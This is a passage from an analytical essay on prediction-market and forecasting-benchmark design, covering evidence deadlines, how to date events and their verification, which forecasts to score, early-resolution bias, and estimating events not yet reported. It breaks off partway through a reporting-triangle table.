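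The formula also explains the odd behaviour of the Strategy price. After the filing, the probability of the event was 1, since Strategy had said that it sold. A price of 80% could then reflect only how likely traders thought the platform was to accept proof from 1 June. For about five hours, they were betting on how Polymarket would interpret its own rules.

AI forecasters face the same two-part problem, especially those that learn from fast feedback. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) presents EvoForesight, a forecasting agent that distils records of its own work into reusable skills. Its developers use each day's news to generate questions about events due to resolve the following day. Codex, an AI agent from OpenAI, then looks up the outcome on the open web and scores the forecast. With a one-day horizon, even a short reporting delay can push confirmation past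 the deadline. Such an agent benefits from separately estimating the probability that the event will happen and the probability that, if it does, anyone will be able to observe it in time, then multiplying the two.

### How Polymarket and Metaculus word deadlines

According to Polymarket's documentation, each market's rules specify a resolution source, an end date and how edge cases are handled. The end date is when the market becomes eligible for resolution. The list doesn't include an evidence deadline, so an author has to add one as an edge case. Polymarket also warns that a market is resolved by its rules and that the title is only a description, so the evidence deadline belongs in the rules even if the title seems clear.

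Some Polymarket contracts have had such a cutoff. The precedents in a version of Polymarket Guide from before the Strategy dispute distinguish the deadline for an event from the deadline for the data. For example, a market on whether an earthquake of magnitude 7.0 or above would strike by the end of July 2025 could stay open until 7 August if the earthquake was not yet on the US Geological Survey's list. Voters could then use another credible source. Such markets also allow a day for revisions to the magnitude.

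Markets on US executive orders have a much shorter grace period. The order must appear in the named source by noon Eastern Time on the day after the deadline. If it does not, the answer is No, even if the president signed the order in time.

Either period would have been long enough for Strategy's filing, which was public almost four hours before noon on 1 June. This strengthens the case for Yes but doesn't settle it. The archive's general principle is that late data count if they arrive within a defined grace period, but the Strategy contract did not define one. The archive's compilers also present the precedents as a supplement to each market's written rules. A trader could reasonably have interpreted the contract's lack of a grace period either way, which is a good reason for authors not to rely on precedent.

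Even the deadline can be unclear if the author omits a time zone. In a market on airline evacuations before March, someone proposed resolving it to No just after midnight Eastern Time on 1 March. But the Federal Aviation Administration, which supplied the data, records incidents in local time, and it was still 28 February in Hawaii. The market could not resolve to No until 5:00 a.m. Eastern Time, which was midnight in Hawaii.

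Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* (November 2024 version) tell authors to specify a time zone and to state in the question's text the period it covers. The guidelines offer the model phrase "this question resolves as Yes if X happens before January 1, 2040", which is an event rule. They separate this period from two administrative dates. The *close date* is when people can last update their predictions. The *resolution date* is when the author expects the outcome to be definite, and it is often a non-binding guess.

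The guidelines have no general rule for an event that happens before the deadline but becomes known after it. They do call for authors to consider edge cases and fall-back criteria, and mention that some questions must resolve on the resolution date according to the best available information. An author can allow time for confirmation by setting the resolution date some weeks after the deadline and explaining why. If the two dates coincide, the instruction to use the best available information works like a report rule.

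Metaculus also recommends the Clairvoyance Test, which it credits to the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock. A question passes if someone who can see the future could say definitively whether its criteria were met. The Strategy contract passes because a clairvoyant would have known about the sale on the day it happened. The test checks whether the event is well defined, but it cannot reveal a gap in the rules on evidence, because a clairvoyant needs no evidence. Question writers should therefore also ask what a careful person would answer using only the public record on the last day of the confirmation period.

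### Choosing the default answer

The question should also state how it resolves if that person finds nothing. The usual default is No, and most events leave little alternative. If Lind stays at Halvern, the company has no reason to announce it, so the usual sign that an event didn't happen is a lack of proof that it did. A platform that cancelled every question lacking proof would remove nearly all the questions whose true answer is No and keep those whose answer is Yes.

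With the earlier numbers, defaulting to No is more reliable under the 30-day rule than under the report rule. Under the 30-day rule, 715 of the 1,000 questions end without proof. The event did not happen in 700 of them, so No is correct 98% of the time. Under the report rule, 850 end without proof and No is correct for the same 700, or 82%.

Cancellation makes more sense when a source should publish a result whether or not the event happened. If a statistics agency fails to release an inflation figure, the missing figure is not evidence that inflation was below 3%. The author of such a question should name a second source and cancel the question if neither source publishes a result.

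A question is harder to resolve when the date of the event is unknown. If Halvern announces on 3 June that Lind has left, without saying when, a default of No could easily be wrong. Treating the question as unresolvable, as *CruxBench* does, avoids recording a false answer. But if a market refunds traders when it cancels a question, those who expect to lose would have a reason to keep the date obscure. Cancelling such questions is less of a problem for a benchmark than for a market. Forecasters need to know at the start which default the author has chosen.

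### Model wording

Galaxy proposes that platforms fix a market's criteria when they list it, label the market as based on either the event or its confirmation, define the standard of evidence, and not let later clarifications change that standard. The following wording does this for the Halvern question, with a 30-day confirmation period and a default of No.

> **Will Lind cease to be chief executive of Halvern between 1 May and 31 May 2026?** This question resolves Yes if Lind stops holding the office, for any reason, between 12:00 a.m. on 1 May and 11:59 p.m. on 31 May 2026, and qualifying evidence becomes public by 11:59 p.m. on 30 June 2026. All times are US Eastern Time and include the final minute. Qualifying evidence is a public statement or regulatory filing by Halvern or, if Halvern publishes neither, reports by two news organisations with independent sources. The evidence must show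 that the departure took effect inside the May window. A range of dates is sufficient if the whole range lies inside the window. If Halvern's statements conflict, the latest one published by 30 June prevails. Forecasting closes at 11:59 p.m. on 31 May, or as soon as qualifying evidence becomes public, if that is earlier. The question can resolve Yes as soon as qualifying evidence is public. If there is none by the end of 30 June, the question resolves No, but not before 1 July. This includes the case in which Lind has clearly left but the public evidence does not show whether the departure took effect inside the window. A court ruling that later annuls the departure does not change the answer. The platform may explain these rules after forecasting opens, but may not change the dates, the standard of evidence or the default answer.

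## Dating the event and choosing which forecast to score

The model wording defines what counts as a yes, but someone still has to find out when Lind left Halvern and when the public could first have known. The event time determines the answer, and the verification time limits which forecasts to score. Sources rarely label either date and often disagree about both.

### Recovering both dates from sources

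Suppose an evaluator's search turns up a newspaper story from 5 June, reporting that Lind left Halvern "last week". That is neither the event time nor the verification time. A careful evaluator would continue as follows:

1. Write down, from the question's wording, exactly what would count as the event.
2. Follow each report back to its own source until no earlier one turns up.
3. Record when the event occurred and when someone announced it, in separate fields.
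4. Group all reports of the same event and give the group one pair of dates.
5. Search for an earlier event that would also qualify, and for evidence against the answer.
6. Record how precise each date is and the range that the evidence allows.

Tracing a news report back to its source can move an event's date by days. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation*, describe an automated search that started from an 18 February news report about a study of Medicare drug costs and found that a medical journal had published the study on 14 February. If a question had asked what the study would find, using 18 February as the cutoff would have admitted four days of forecasts from people who could already have read it.

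The same work introduces TimesX, a benchmark that tests whether news helps models forecast prices and search trends. For each event, it stores an announcement date, an occurrence date and a label for how the two relate. A *scheduled* event is announced in advance, a *contemporaneous* one is announced as it happens, and a *retrospective* report covers a past event. A model may see an event only if it was announced before the forecast period begins. For example, the oil-producing countries of OPEC+ agreed on 2 June 2024 to extend production cuts until September, so a model forecasting petrol prices from 1 September can use that news.

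Sorting news by occurrence date would hide announced plans until they took effect, even though they were already public. It would also place Lind's dismissal in the news of 28 May, so a model forecasting on 30 May could read about it four days before Halvern published it.

An announcement of a future event does not prove that the event will happen. Halvern's notice of 3 June names Marsh as chief executive from 1 September, but Marsh could withdraw in July. For a question about whether Marsh takes office, the earliest possible verification time is 1 September.

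Grouping questions by event matters most when several depend on the same event. In *CruxBench*, models propose subquestions whose answers should move the price of a prediction market, and the developers compare the average price in the 24 hours before each answer with the average in the 24 hours after. Their first attempt at dating sometimes gave the same event different times, so a second model groups the subquestions by event and assigns each group the earliest time at which the evidence plausibly became public. An arrest and a later formal charge belong in different groups if the question requires a charge.

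The second model must also give the basis for the time it reports. The best basis is a source that gives the hour, followed by a documented convention, such as the 8:30 a.m. Eastern Time release of US employment figures. The instructions convert that time to 12:30 UTC, which is correct in summer but an hour early in winter. If only the date is known, the model must use midnight UTC at the start of that day rather than an estimated hour. This is a cautious cutoff because it excludes every forecast from a day on which the answer may already have been public.

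An evaluator's record for the Halvern question might look like this, in Eastern Time:

| | Earliest possible | Latest possible | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event time | 28 May, 12:00 a.m. | 28 May, 11:59 p.m. | Date given in Halvern's notice |
| Verification time | 3 June, 8:00 a.m. | 3 June, 8:00 a.m. | Time stamp on the notice |

A range of possible times is often enough. If the whole range for the event falls on one side of the deadline, as it did for Strategy's bitcoin sale, the exact time doesn't affect the answer. For the verification time, the evaluator should use the earliest possible value as the forecast cutoff, since a later one might admit forecasts from people who had seen the proof.

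### Dating a No

If Lind stays, no event occurs that could be dated. The board could still have acted until midnight on 31 May, so a No is normally dated to that deadline, even though the platform records it only after the confirmation period.

*CruxBench* normally dates a No from the question's deadline. It allows an earlier date only if a binding physical, legal or procedural constraint had already ruled out a Yes and someone could have known this at the time. Its instructions give the example of a question about whether NASA will complete a launch rehearsal before 16 February. On 3 February NASA abandons the first attempt, announces that it needs a second and moves the launch to March. The No still dates from 16 February, because NASA could have changed its schedule again. If the deadline had been 5 February and a second attempt within two days had been physically impossible, the No would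 date from 3 February.

The ban on hindsight is necessary because a No can look inevitable afterwards. Suppose Lind signs a new three-year contract on 10 May and is still in office in July. The No should not be dated to 10 May, because boards do dismiss chief executives who have contracts. Using that date would throw out three weeks of forecasts, including those of anyone who wrongly expected a dismissal, and the remaining forecasters would look better than they were. If the question had instead been whether shareholders would re-elect Lind at the company's only general meeting in May, a lost vote on 12 May would have settled it that day.

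### How well automated dating works

Checking dates by hand is slow, so recent benchmarks use language models for most of the work. *CruxBench* compared its system's output with human checks on about 20 questions from each of eight models. The two agreed in 92.6% of cases. The system gave the right yes-or-no answer for 96.9% of questions and also gave the right date for 95.7% of those.

These figures cover only the questions that the system resolved, which excludes any without a reliable time for the first qualifying event. The developers examined 50 unresolvable questions and attributed nine to timing, a category that includes events inside the window whose official data came out afterwards. Late confirmations are therefore among the cases that the system tends to leave out. Even when it resolves such a question, every timestamp must fall inside the question's window, so a dismissal on 28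 May that became public on 3 June, after the window closed, could not receive its true verification time.

Tan, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *LEAF*, had 47 specialists check a different kind of date, that of the news items their benchmark gives to models. An item dated too early can expose a model to information from after the cutoff. One item that appeared to predate a cutoff of 17 June 2025 contained information from 7 September. To prevent this, two fact-checking models from different companies examine each item, and the benchmark keeps it only if both judge it authentic and agree on when it became public.

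| 500 items checked by specialists | Without fact-checking | With fact-checking |
|---|---|---|
| Correct dates | 305 | 405 |
| Items that leaked later information | 43 | 8 |

The checked dates were correct for 91% to 93% of items about geopolitics, weather and finance, but for only 46% of items about electricity. Five of the eight remaining leaks were off by a single day, which Tan and colleagues consider negligible for forecasts three or seven days ahead, but it would matter for a question with a deadline on that day. These are publication dates, which help to establish verification time, but a system could date every article correctly and still misdate the events described in them.

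The automated search behind TimesX did better in a smaller audit, where Liu and colleagues found that 47 of 50 dates exactly matched a human's. Two were a day or two late, which withholds news from a model but doesn't leak any. One was a day early because the event happened in several stages.

Events with several stages are the main obstacle to dating. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Information Leakage at Population Scale*, tried to date the events behind 1,151 Polymarket contracts on military, corporate and regulatory matters. For 709 of them, the models found no date that met the confidence threshold of roughly two agreeing sources. Nechepurenko then had a model from a different provider repeat the dating for a sample of 50 contracts, which gave two dates to compare for 45 of them.

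| Type of event | Contracts compared | Same date | Within 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military and corporate events | 19 | 78.9% | 89.5% |
| Scheduled announcements | 12 | 50.0% | 58.3% |
| Formal regulatory and legal processes | 14 | 35.7% | 50.0% |
| All | 45 | 57.8% | 68.9% |

The target was 90% agreement on the exact date. According to Nechepurenko, the models mostly agreed about what had happened but dated it to different moments. Officials may announce a regulatory decision on one date and ratify it on another, and it may take effect on a third. A question writer can resolve this ambiguity by naming the stage that counts, but better searching cannot.

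Agreement between models does not prove that their date is right. *Empirical Evaluation of Deadline-Resolved Information Leakage on Documented Polymarket Insider Cases* (Nechepurenko, 2026) lists a contract on whether military action against Iran would end by 10 or 11 April. The model returned 28 February, which is when the conflict began. Writing down what would count as the event before searching for its date is meant to catch this mistake.

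Small dating errors, such as reporting delays, change a larger share of answers when the window is short. If a system records every event one day late, and events are equally likely on each day, the answer changes for about 3% of events in a 31-day window and 14% in a seven-day window. When the recorded date sets the cutoff for forecasts, the same error matters whenever someone made a forecast during the extra day.

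### Cutting off forecasts by event or by resolution

Once the dates are known, an evaluator has to choose which forecast to score. An *event-based* cutoff takes the last forecast before the event, or one from a set time before it. A *resolution-based* cutoff counts back from when the platform recorded its answer, which is convenient because the evaluator doesn't have to search for dates.

Trading often continues after the result is known, so counting back from resolution may select a price from after that point. News outlets called the 2024 US presidential race before 11 a.m. Eastern Time on the Wednesday after the election, but Polymarket's $3.6 billion contract could not resolve until UMA's two-hour challenge period had passed (Fortune, 2024). A price from that gap mostly reflects the reported result.

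The distortion can reverse a comparison between two platforms. Suppose both run a contract on the winning candidate, and each platform's price stays the same during the last day before the race is called. Platform A resolves its contract 36 hours after the call, and Platform B resolves its contract after eight hours.

| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Price 24 hours before the race is called | 0.68 | 0.72 |
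| Brier score of that price | 0.1024 | 0.0784 |
| Price 24 hours before resolution | 0.98 | 0.72 |
| Brier score of that price | 0.0004 | 0.0784 |

Platform B had the better forecast, but Platform A looks almost perfect if each platform is scored on its forecast from 24 hours before resolution. Platform A resolved so late that the race had already been over for 12 hours when that forecast was made, while Platform B's scored forecast came 16 hours before the call.

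The same effect appears in real prices. For 23,776 resolved political markets on Polymarket and its competitor Kalshi, the average calibration error was 0.013 using prices from before outcomes were known, and 0.006 using the last price before settlement. *Calibration error* is the gap between prices and how often the events happen. In a perfectly calibrated market, 70% of events priced at 0.70 happen. Last prices cluster near zero and one because most traders already know the result, which makes the prices look well calibrated.

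The cutoffs behind the 0.013 figure were partly approximate. For elections, the cutoff was midnight UTC at the start of election day, before any US polls closed. Other political events have no equally clear moment, so their cutoff was 24 hours before trading closed on Polymarket and 12 hours before it closed on Kalshi. Some of the prices used for these events may still date from after the outcome. Part of the difference may also be real, since forecasters learn more as an event approaches.

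A resolution-based cutoff can also make a market look worse than it was. Nechepurenko examined a Polymarket contract on whether US forces would enter Iran by 30 April 2026. Traders had staked $269 million on it. On 3 April, news organisations reported that US special forces had entered Iran in an operation connected with an F-15E aircraft.

| Date | Price of Yes | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 18 March | 0.25 | First price |
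| 3 April | 0.335 just before, 0.26 on average that day | US forces enter Iran |
| 4 April | 0.17 | |
| 5 April | 0.015 | |
| 8 April | 0.002 | |
| 9 April | | The contract resolves Yes |

Prices from 4 April onwards are daily averages. Traders were confident of a No even though the event had apparently already happened. The operation was public, but traders did not expect it to count as an entry.

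To test for early knowledge, Nechepurenko calculates how much of the price's total movement had taken place by a given moment:

leakage = (price at that moment − opening price) / (final value − opening price).

Using the price just before the event, the result is (0.335 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = +0.113, so about 11% of the movement towards Yes came before the news. Using the price an hour before resolution, which was close to 0.002, the result is −0.331, which suggests that the market had moved the wrong way. The Brier score changes just as sharply, from 0.44 for a forecast of 0.335 to almost 1, the worst possible score, for a forecast of 0.002.

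The earlier price was a forecast of whether US forces would enter Iran, and the later one of whether the people settling the contract would call the operation an entry. An evaluator interested in geopolitical judgement should score the earlier price, and could use the later one only to study how well traders anticipate rulings.

The Iran contract shows that the choice of date can reverse a result, but a single case can't show how often this happens. It was chosen because it was the only one of 18 related contracts that met all of the study's requirements. Its event time is also less exact than the arithmetic implies. The time is recorded as midnight UTC, which looks like a date without an hour, and the news sources agreed only to within 12 hours. In the larger study, Nechepurenko classed the Iran contracts in the collection as too ambiguous to score. Of the 88 contracts scored in that study,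 only 12 had scores that stayed reasonably stable when the anchor moved by a few hours.

### When the event is secret for a time

An election result can be verified soon after the event, so cutting off forecasts just before the event works well. The Halvern case is harder because the dismissal stayed secret for six days. A forecast made from public sources on 30 May is as valid as one made on 20 May, but an event-time cutoff would exclude it.

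The rule is simple, but the few valid forecasts it discards all come from questions whose answer is yes, because only those questions can involve a secret dismissal. It keeps every forecast made on the same days for questions whose answer is no.

Suppose 1,000 companies face the same question as Halvern. On the morning of 31 May, none has announced a departure, but 200 have already dismissed their chief executives in secret. Ten more will do so that day, and the other 790 will not. A forecaster who knows these proportions, but not which company is which, should give each departure a probability of 0.21. The table compares that forecast with one of 0.01.

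| Forecast for every company | Average Brier score, cutoff at verification time | Average Brier score, cutoff at event time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.21 | 0.166 | 0.051 |
| 0.01 | 0.206 | 0.012 |

If the cutoff is the verification time, all 1,000 forecasts count and the honest forecaster scores better. Moving the cutoff to the event time removes the 200 cases in which the dismissal had already happened in secret. Ten of the remaining 800 answers are yes, so the forecaster who reported 0.01 scores much better. Anyone who understood this rule would ignore the possibility that a dismissal had already happened, even though that was by far the most likely reason for the answer to be yes.

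The Brier score no longer rewards honesty here because the forecaster cannot tell which forecasts will count. A cutoff avoids this problem if people can tell, when they forecast, whether it has passed. Probability theorists call such a cutoff a *stopping time*. Verification time qualifies because it is public by definition, so anyone following the news can tell whether proof has appeared. Event time qualifies only when the event is immediately visible. Resolution time also qualifies, but it counts forecasts from people who have already read the answer.

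### Closing a question retroactively

Some platforms have dealt with early events by *retroactive closing*. After the event, they declare that the question closed at some earlier moment and ignore any forecasts made after that moment. A draft Metaculus policy says that if the outcome will be determined at a known time, as in a contest between known competitors, the question should close immediately before that time. If the time is unknown but the outcome probably doesn't depend on it, the question's text should specify retroactive closing.

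The independence condition is important. Suppose Halvern's board is choosing between Marsh and one other candidate, and the question asks which it will pick. The board decides in secret on 20 August and announces its choice a week later. Dropping the forecasts made during that week does little harm if the date of the decision is unrelated to who was chosen, because Marsh is then no more or less likely to be the choice among the remaining forecasts.

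A question with a deadline does not meet the condition, because the answer is yes if the event happens before the deadline. Closing such a question just before a visible event is harmless, but closing it a day earlier, to be safe, creates the same bias on a smaller scale. Forecasts from that last day then count only if the event does not happen, so forecasters have a reason to lower their probabilities every day.

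Questions with deadlines therefore need a closing rule announced in advance, like the one in the model wording, which closes the question at the deadline or the first public proof, whichever is earlier. If the platform notices the proof late, it can still remove forecasts made after verification time. This change is also retroactive, but it follows a rule that forecasters already knew and could apply themselves.

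### Forecasts from insiders

The best argument for cutting off forecasts at event time is that somebody may know about an event while it is still secret. A Halvern director who forecast a 99% chance on 30 May was reporting a known fact. This is a real concern in prediction markets. Nechepurenko cites a study of 1.72 million Polymarket accounts that identified 1,950 as candidates for trading on non-public information. In April 2026, the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives markets, took action against a serving soldier it accused of trading on classified intelligence in a contract about Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan leader.

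But an event-time cutoff is a poor remedy. It removes the director's forecast of 30 May along with every honest forecast made that day, and keeps a forecast from 27 May by a director who had seen the agenda for the next day's meeting. People who plan an event know about it before it happens, so a cutoff based on when it happens can't exclude their earlier forecasts.

Removing suspicious forecasts one by one is risky too, because suspicion usually falls on forecasts that succeeded. In November 2026, the New York Times raised questions about a Polymarket trader's winning bets on US Senate races. Abrams (2026), in *Onchain data casts doubt on insider-trading theory*, found that the trader's wider record suggested other explanations. An evaluator who deletes bets because they were early and correct will delete some good forecasts and make the remaining forecasters look less skilled than they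 are.

A better approach is to exclude people by their position before anyone knows the outcome. A platform can bar Halvern's directors, employees and advisers from the Halvern question. Insiders are less of a problem in a benchmark where an AI system reads only public documents. They can still affect the test indirectly if it compares the system's forecasts with a market price or gives the system that price as an input. In that case, the evaluator should record the event time alongside the score so that readers can see whether the price moved between the event and its disclosure.

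Reporting a separate average for forecasts made between when an event happened and when it became verifiable would be a mistake. That interval exists only when the answer is yes, so a system that always answered 100% would get a perfect score.

### One forecast or many

Even with a sound cutoff, a system may make dozens of forecasts on a question that stays open for a month. The simplest solution is to choose a date in advance, such as one week before the deadline, and score the latest forecast on every question still open on that date. Counting back a week from the event works only when the event's date is known in advance, as with an election, because a forecaster can't tell on a given day whether something like a dismissal is a week away.

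Scoring only one forecast wastes information about how quickly a system reacts to news. The obvious alternative is to average a system's daily scores over the days when the question was open, but this introduces another bias. Consider a two-day question about an event that would be public immediately. The event has a 10% chance of happening on the first day and a 10% chance of happening on the second, so the honest forecast on the first morning is 0.20. If the event happens that day, the question closes and the first forecast makes up the whole average. Otherwise, it makes up half. Because an early Yes gives the forecast double weight, the report with the best expected score is

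(0.10 × 1 + 0.10 × 0.5) / (0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 0.5) ≈ 0.27.

Dividing the total by the number of days originally scheduled removes the incentive to exaggerate, because each day's forecast then has the same weight whatever happens. Days after verification add nothing to anyone's total. Questions that end early have lower totals, so the evaluator should compare systems only on the same set of questions.

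Taking each day's forecast at midnight also makes the cutoff easier to apply when the evaluator knows the date of the proof but not the hour. If Halvern's notice appeared sometime on 3 June, the forecast from the start of that day must have come before it, and the forecast from the start of 4 June came after. The evaluator can keep the first and drop the second without guessing when the notice went online.

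## Deciding how long to wait for late confirmations

After choosing which forecasts to score, evaluators have to decide when to score them. AI developers want results while a model is still new, but early answers differ systematically from late ones. Scoring only the resolved questions can make events seem more common than they are, and counting unresolved questions as No can make events seem rarer than they are.

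Most questions with a deadline can resolve early in only one direction. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example "Will a new human land on the Moon before 2030?" A landing would resolve the question as Yes the same day, but it can't resolve as No until 2030. A confirmation period further extends the wait for a No.

A question's wording determines which answer can come early. "Will Lind remain chief executive until the end of May?" can resolve No early, but it can't resolve Yes until the end of May. Such questions are less common than those where only a Yes can come early. In *Time preference effects in forecasting*, Hoga and Lehmann (2026) sorted 2,005 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus by hand. In 798 of them only a Yes could come early, and in 197 only a No. Another 775 depended on an event with a fixed date, such as an election, and the remaining 235 were ambiguous, in some cases because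 either answer could come early.

### Early answers that are mostly Yes

Suppose a forecaster correctly gives a 30% chance to each of 200 events. Half have a deadline in one year and half in ten years, and the ten-year events that happen are equally likely to do so in any of the ten years. After one year, the short questions have produced 30 Yeses and 70 Nos. The long questions have produced three Yeses and no Nos, because the other 97 are still open. Of the 103 resolved questions, 33 (32%) are Yes, so the forecaster's 30% seems slightly too low even though it was correct for all 200 events.

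*Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (Lehmann, 2025) demonstrates the effect with a simulation of 100,000 independent events, each with its own probability distribution over time and a random deadline. The simulated forecaster knows every distribution and reports the exact probability that the event will happen by its deadline, so no forecaster could do better. Lehmann then measures calibration at ten successive points in time, using only the forecasts that have resolved by then. Among these, events happen more often than forecast at every point except the last, when all deadlines have passed and the forecaster looks perfectly calibrated.

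The same bias appears in real data. In August 2024, Lehmann collected 435,259 forecasts on 2,018 resolved Metaculus questions. Only 35 of the questions were not yet due. One was whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by 11 September 2026, which they had done in 2021. Including the 35 questions raised the frequency of events for a given forecast by 1.47 percentage points. So few questions could have this effect because, according to Lehmann, they had all resolved Yes. Metaculus corrects for the bias in its public track record.

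Lehmann's remedy is to keep only questions whose scheduled date had passed when the researcher collected the data. This discards some valid answers, but keeping them would mean including long-dated questions that resolved Yes while excluding similar ones that are still open.

If a question has a confirmation period, the date to use is the first day the platform could have recorded either answer. For the Halvern question, that is 1 July. A researcher who collected data on 15 June and filtered by deadline would include every question about a chief executive known by then to have left in May, but none about those who stayed.

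Filtering doesn't help when all the deadlines are far away. In 2008 the US Geological Survey published 30-year earthquake probabilities for California. Earthquakes of up to magnitude 7.1 struck near Ridgecrest in 2019, in an area where the survey had put the chance of one above magnitude 6.7 at less than 10%. It is too early to call the forecast poor on that evidence, because the probabilities for areas that have stayed quiet can't be settled until 2038. Lehmann suggests that evaluators who can't wait could assume a constant yearly risk. On that assumption, a 10% chance over 30 years implies about 4% over the first 11, which they could compare with the record so far. Asking forecasters at the start for a probability for each year would be better, because evaluators could then score the years that have passed.

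### Impatient forecasters

The bias from early resolution can hide a real error in the opposite direction. Hoga and Lehmann restricted their analysis to questions that had to be settled by August 2024. When forecasters gave an event a 25% chance, it happened 23.2% of the time if it had a fixed date, but only 17.1% of the time if it could happen at any point before a deadline. Forecasts for the events with deadlines were too high, and adding questions that had resolved early would have made those forecasts look more accurate.

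Hoga and Lehmann blame impatience. Metaculus awards reputation points soon after an event happens, while a forecaster who correctly expected nothing has to wait until the deadline. Someone who values early rewards more will therefore overstate the chance of a Yes. If *p* is the true probability of the event, *e* is the probability that it happens early and *r* is the extra value of an early reward, the best report under the Brier score is

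(*p* + *er*) / (1 + *er*).

With *p* = 0.30, *e* = 0.20 and *r* = 0.10, the best report is about 0.31.

The gap remained after Hoga and Lehmann adjusted for the questions' topics and compared each of 202 forecasters with their own record on fixed-date events. But impatience probably doesn't explain all of it. By their formula, a forecaster who believes the chance is 17% would report 25% only if an early reward were worth at least 60% more than a later one. Late confirmation could contribute, since events that came to light too late would count as No, but about a quarter of the events would have to be missed this way to account for the difference between 23.2% and 17.1%.

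The incentive disappears, whatever its size, if an evaluator releases all the scores for a group of questions on one fixed date, because the score for a correct Yes then arrives no sooner than the score for a correct No.

### A clue for the test-taker

A set that contains only resolved questions also gives the system being tested information about the answers. Paleka and colleagues use the example of a 2021 question, "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100 years old?" She died in 2022, so researchers running a backtest in 2025 might include the question as resolved. But she would have turned 100 in 2026, so a system that knows the test is taking place in 2025 can infer that the answer must be No, because nobody could have confirmed a Yes yet.

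More often, the clue points to Yes. Paleka and colleagues found the question "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" in a dataset by Halawi and colleagues (2024), who had selected questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024. The question could have resolved by then only if the answer was Yes. At least 3.8% of the questions in that dataset had resolved early and so required no forecasting. In a dataset by Tao and colleagues (2025), the share was at least 10%.

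These shares are large enough to affect a ranking. Suppose ten questions in a set of 100 resolved Yes early. A system that gives each of them a probability of 0.30 without using the clue adds 10 × 0.49 / 100 = 0.049 to its average Brier score, while a system that uses the clue and answers 1 adds nothing. For comparison, *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) reported a gap of 0.020 in autumn 2025 between the best language model and superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records.

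A participant in a forecasting competition for AI systems described this clue in 2022, saying that one could score well by leaning towards Yes on dates long before a question's deadline. In the forum thread *Forecasting* (2022), the organisers of Autocast agreed that this provided "some signal" and that good models should use it, but doubted that it was enough by itself for a high score.

Paleka and colleagues recommend keeping a question only if evaluators could have verified every possible answer by the time of the test. This is in effect Lehmann's filter, so one check removes both the bias and the clue. But it leaves fewer questions, and small question sets are already a problem for backtests.

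### Closing the books too early

An evaluator who has applied the filter might still shorten the wait by counting every unproved event as a No. Suppose 100 companies, including Halvern, hold board meetings on 28 May, and forecasters in a benchmark predict whether each board will dismiss its chief executive that day. Thirty boards do, but only 12 of the dismissals (40%) are public a week later. The other 18 become public over the following three weeks. Forecaster A gave every company a probability of 0.30, and Forecaster B gave each 0.12.

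| Date of scoring | Dismissals proved | Brier score of A | Brier score of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 June | 12 | 0.138 | 0.106 |
| 11 June | 21 | 0.174 | 0.174 |
| 18 June | 27 | 0.198 | 0.220 |
| 25 June | 30 | 0.210 | 0.242 |

On 4 June B has the better score, although A's forecast matches the true rate exactly, because B's 0.12 happens to match the share of companies whose dismissals are already public. The scores are equal on 11 June, and by 25 June A has the better one. Both scores get worse over time, though neither forecast changes.

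Scoring only the 12 proved dismissals on 4 June would put A ahead, with 0.490 against 0.774 (lower is better), but it would reward high probabilities regardless of how well they separate companies with dismissals from those without. Answering 0.99 for every company would score 0.0001 and beat both.

### Estimating how many events are still hidden

Insurers face the same problem on a larger scale. Friedland (2010) explains in the actuarial textbook *Estimating Unpaid Claims Using Basic Techniques* that an insurer may not know the full cost of a year's policies until years later. It must still report its results regularly. As early as the 1960s, New York law required insurers to hold reserves for all losses that had already occurred, "whether reported or unreported". Actuaries call accidents that have happened but haven't yet led to a claim *incurred but not reported*. The 18 dismissals still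 secret on 4 June are in the same position.

To estimate how many events are hidden, actuaries use the delays in earlier cases. Let *F*(*t*) be the share of events that become public within *t* days of happening. In the example, *F*(7) = 0.40. If *K* events are public after *t* days, the estimated total is

*K* / *F*(*t*) = 12 / 0.40 = 30.

Crevecoeur, Antonio and Verbelen (2018), in *Modeling the number of hidden events subject to observation delay*, show why division is the right correction. They assume the number of events on a given day follows a Poisson distribution with unknown mean λ. If each event independently has probability *F* of being public by now, the number of public events also follows a Poisson distribution, with mean λ*F*. Without the terms that do not involve λ, the log-likelihood of observing *K* public events is *K* log λ − λ*F*, which is highest when λ = *K*/*F*.

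The same idea can correct a Brier score before all the answers are in. A No adds *q*² to a forecaster's total, where *q* is the forecast, and a Yes adds (1 − *q*)², which equals *q*² + (1 − 2*q*). An evaluator can therefore start by scoring every question as No, then add (1 − 2*q*) for each proved Yes. Since only a share *F* of the Yeses has been proved, the evaluator divides the second part by *F*:

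corrected score = [sum of *q*² over all questions + (sum of (1 − 2*q*) over proved Yeses) / *F*] / number of questions.

On 4 June this gives A a score of (9 + 12 × 0.40 / 0.40) / 100 = 0.210 and B a score of (1.44 + 12 × 0.76 / 0.40) / 100 = 0.242. These are the same as the final scores, which would otherwise be available three weeks later.

The result is exact only because precisely 40% of the dismissals were public. If each of the 30 had an independent 40% chance of being public, the number proved by 4 June would typically vary by two or three either way. About 9% of the time, eight or fewer would be proved, and the corrected scores would still put B ahead. The formula also assumes that the events already proved are typical of the hidden ones. It can correct an average, but it can't show which of the 88 open questions will turn out to be Yes.

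If the question has a confirmation period, some events may become public too late to count. To predict the official score, an evaluator should replace *F*(*t*) in the formula with *F*(*t*) divided by the share of events that become public before the period ends.

### Reading the delay curve from incomplete records

An evaluator has to estimate *F* from past events, and the records of the most recent ones are still incomplete. Epidemiologists deal with this constantly, because people fall ill days before their cases reach a database. *Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data* (Johnson, Tang and colleagues, 2026) adapts a method that insurers call the *chain ladder*. The method starts with a *reporting triangle*, which groups events by when they happened and counts how many were known after each delay.

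Suppose the benchmark asked the same question about other companies' board meetings on three earlier Thursdays in May, and that no dismissal of this kind has taken more than 28 days to become public. On 4 June the evaluator has these running totals of proved dismissals:

| Date of meetings | After 7 days | After 14 days | After 21 days | After 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 May | 8 | 14 | 18 | 20 |
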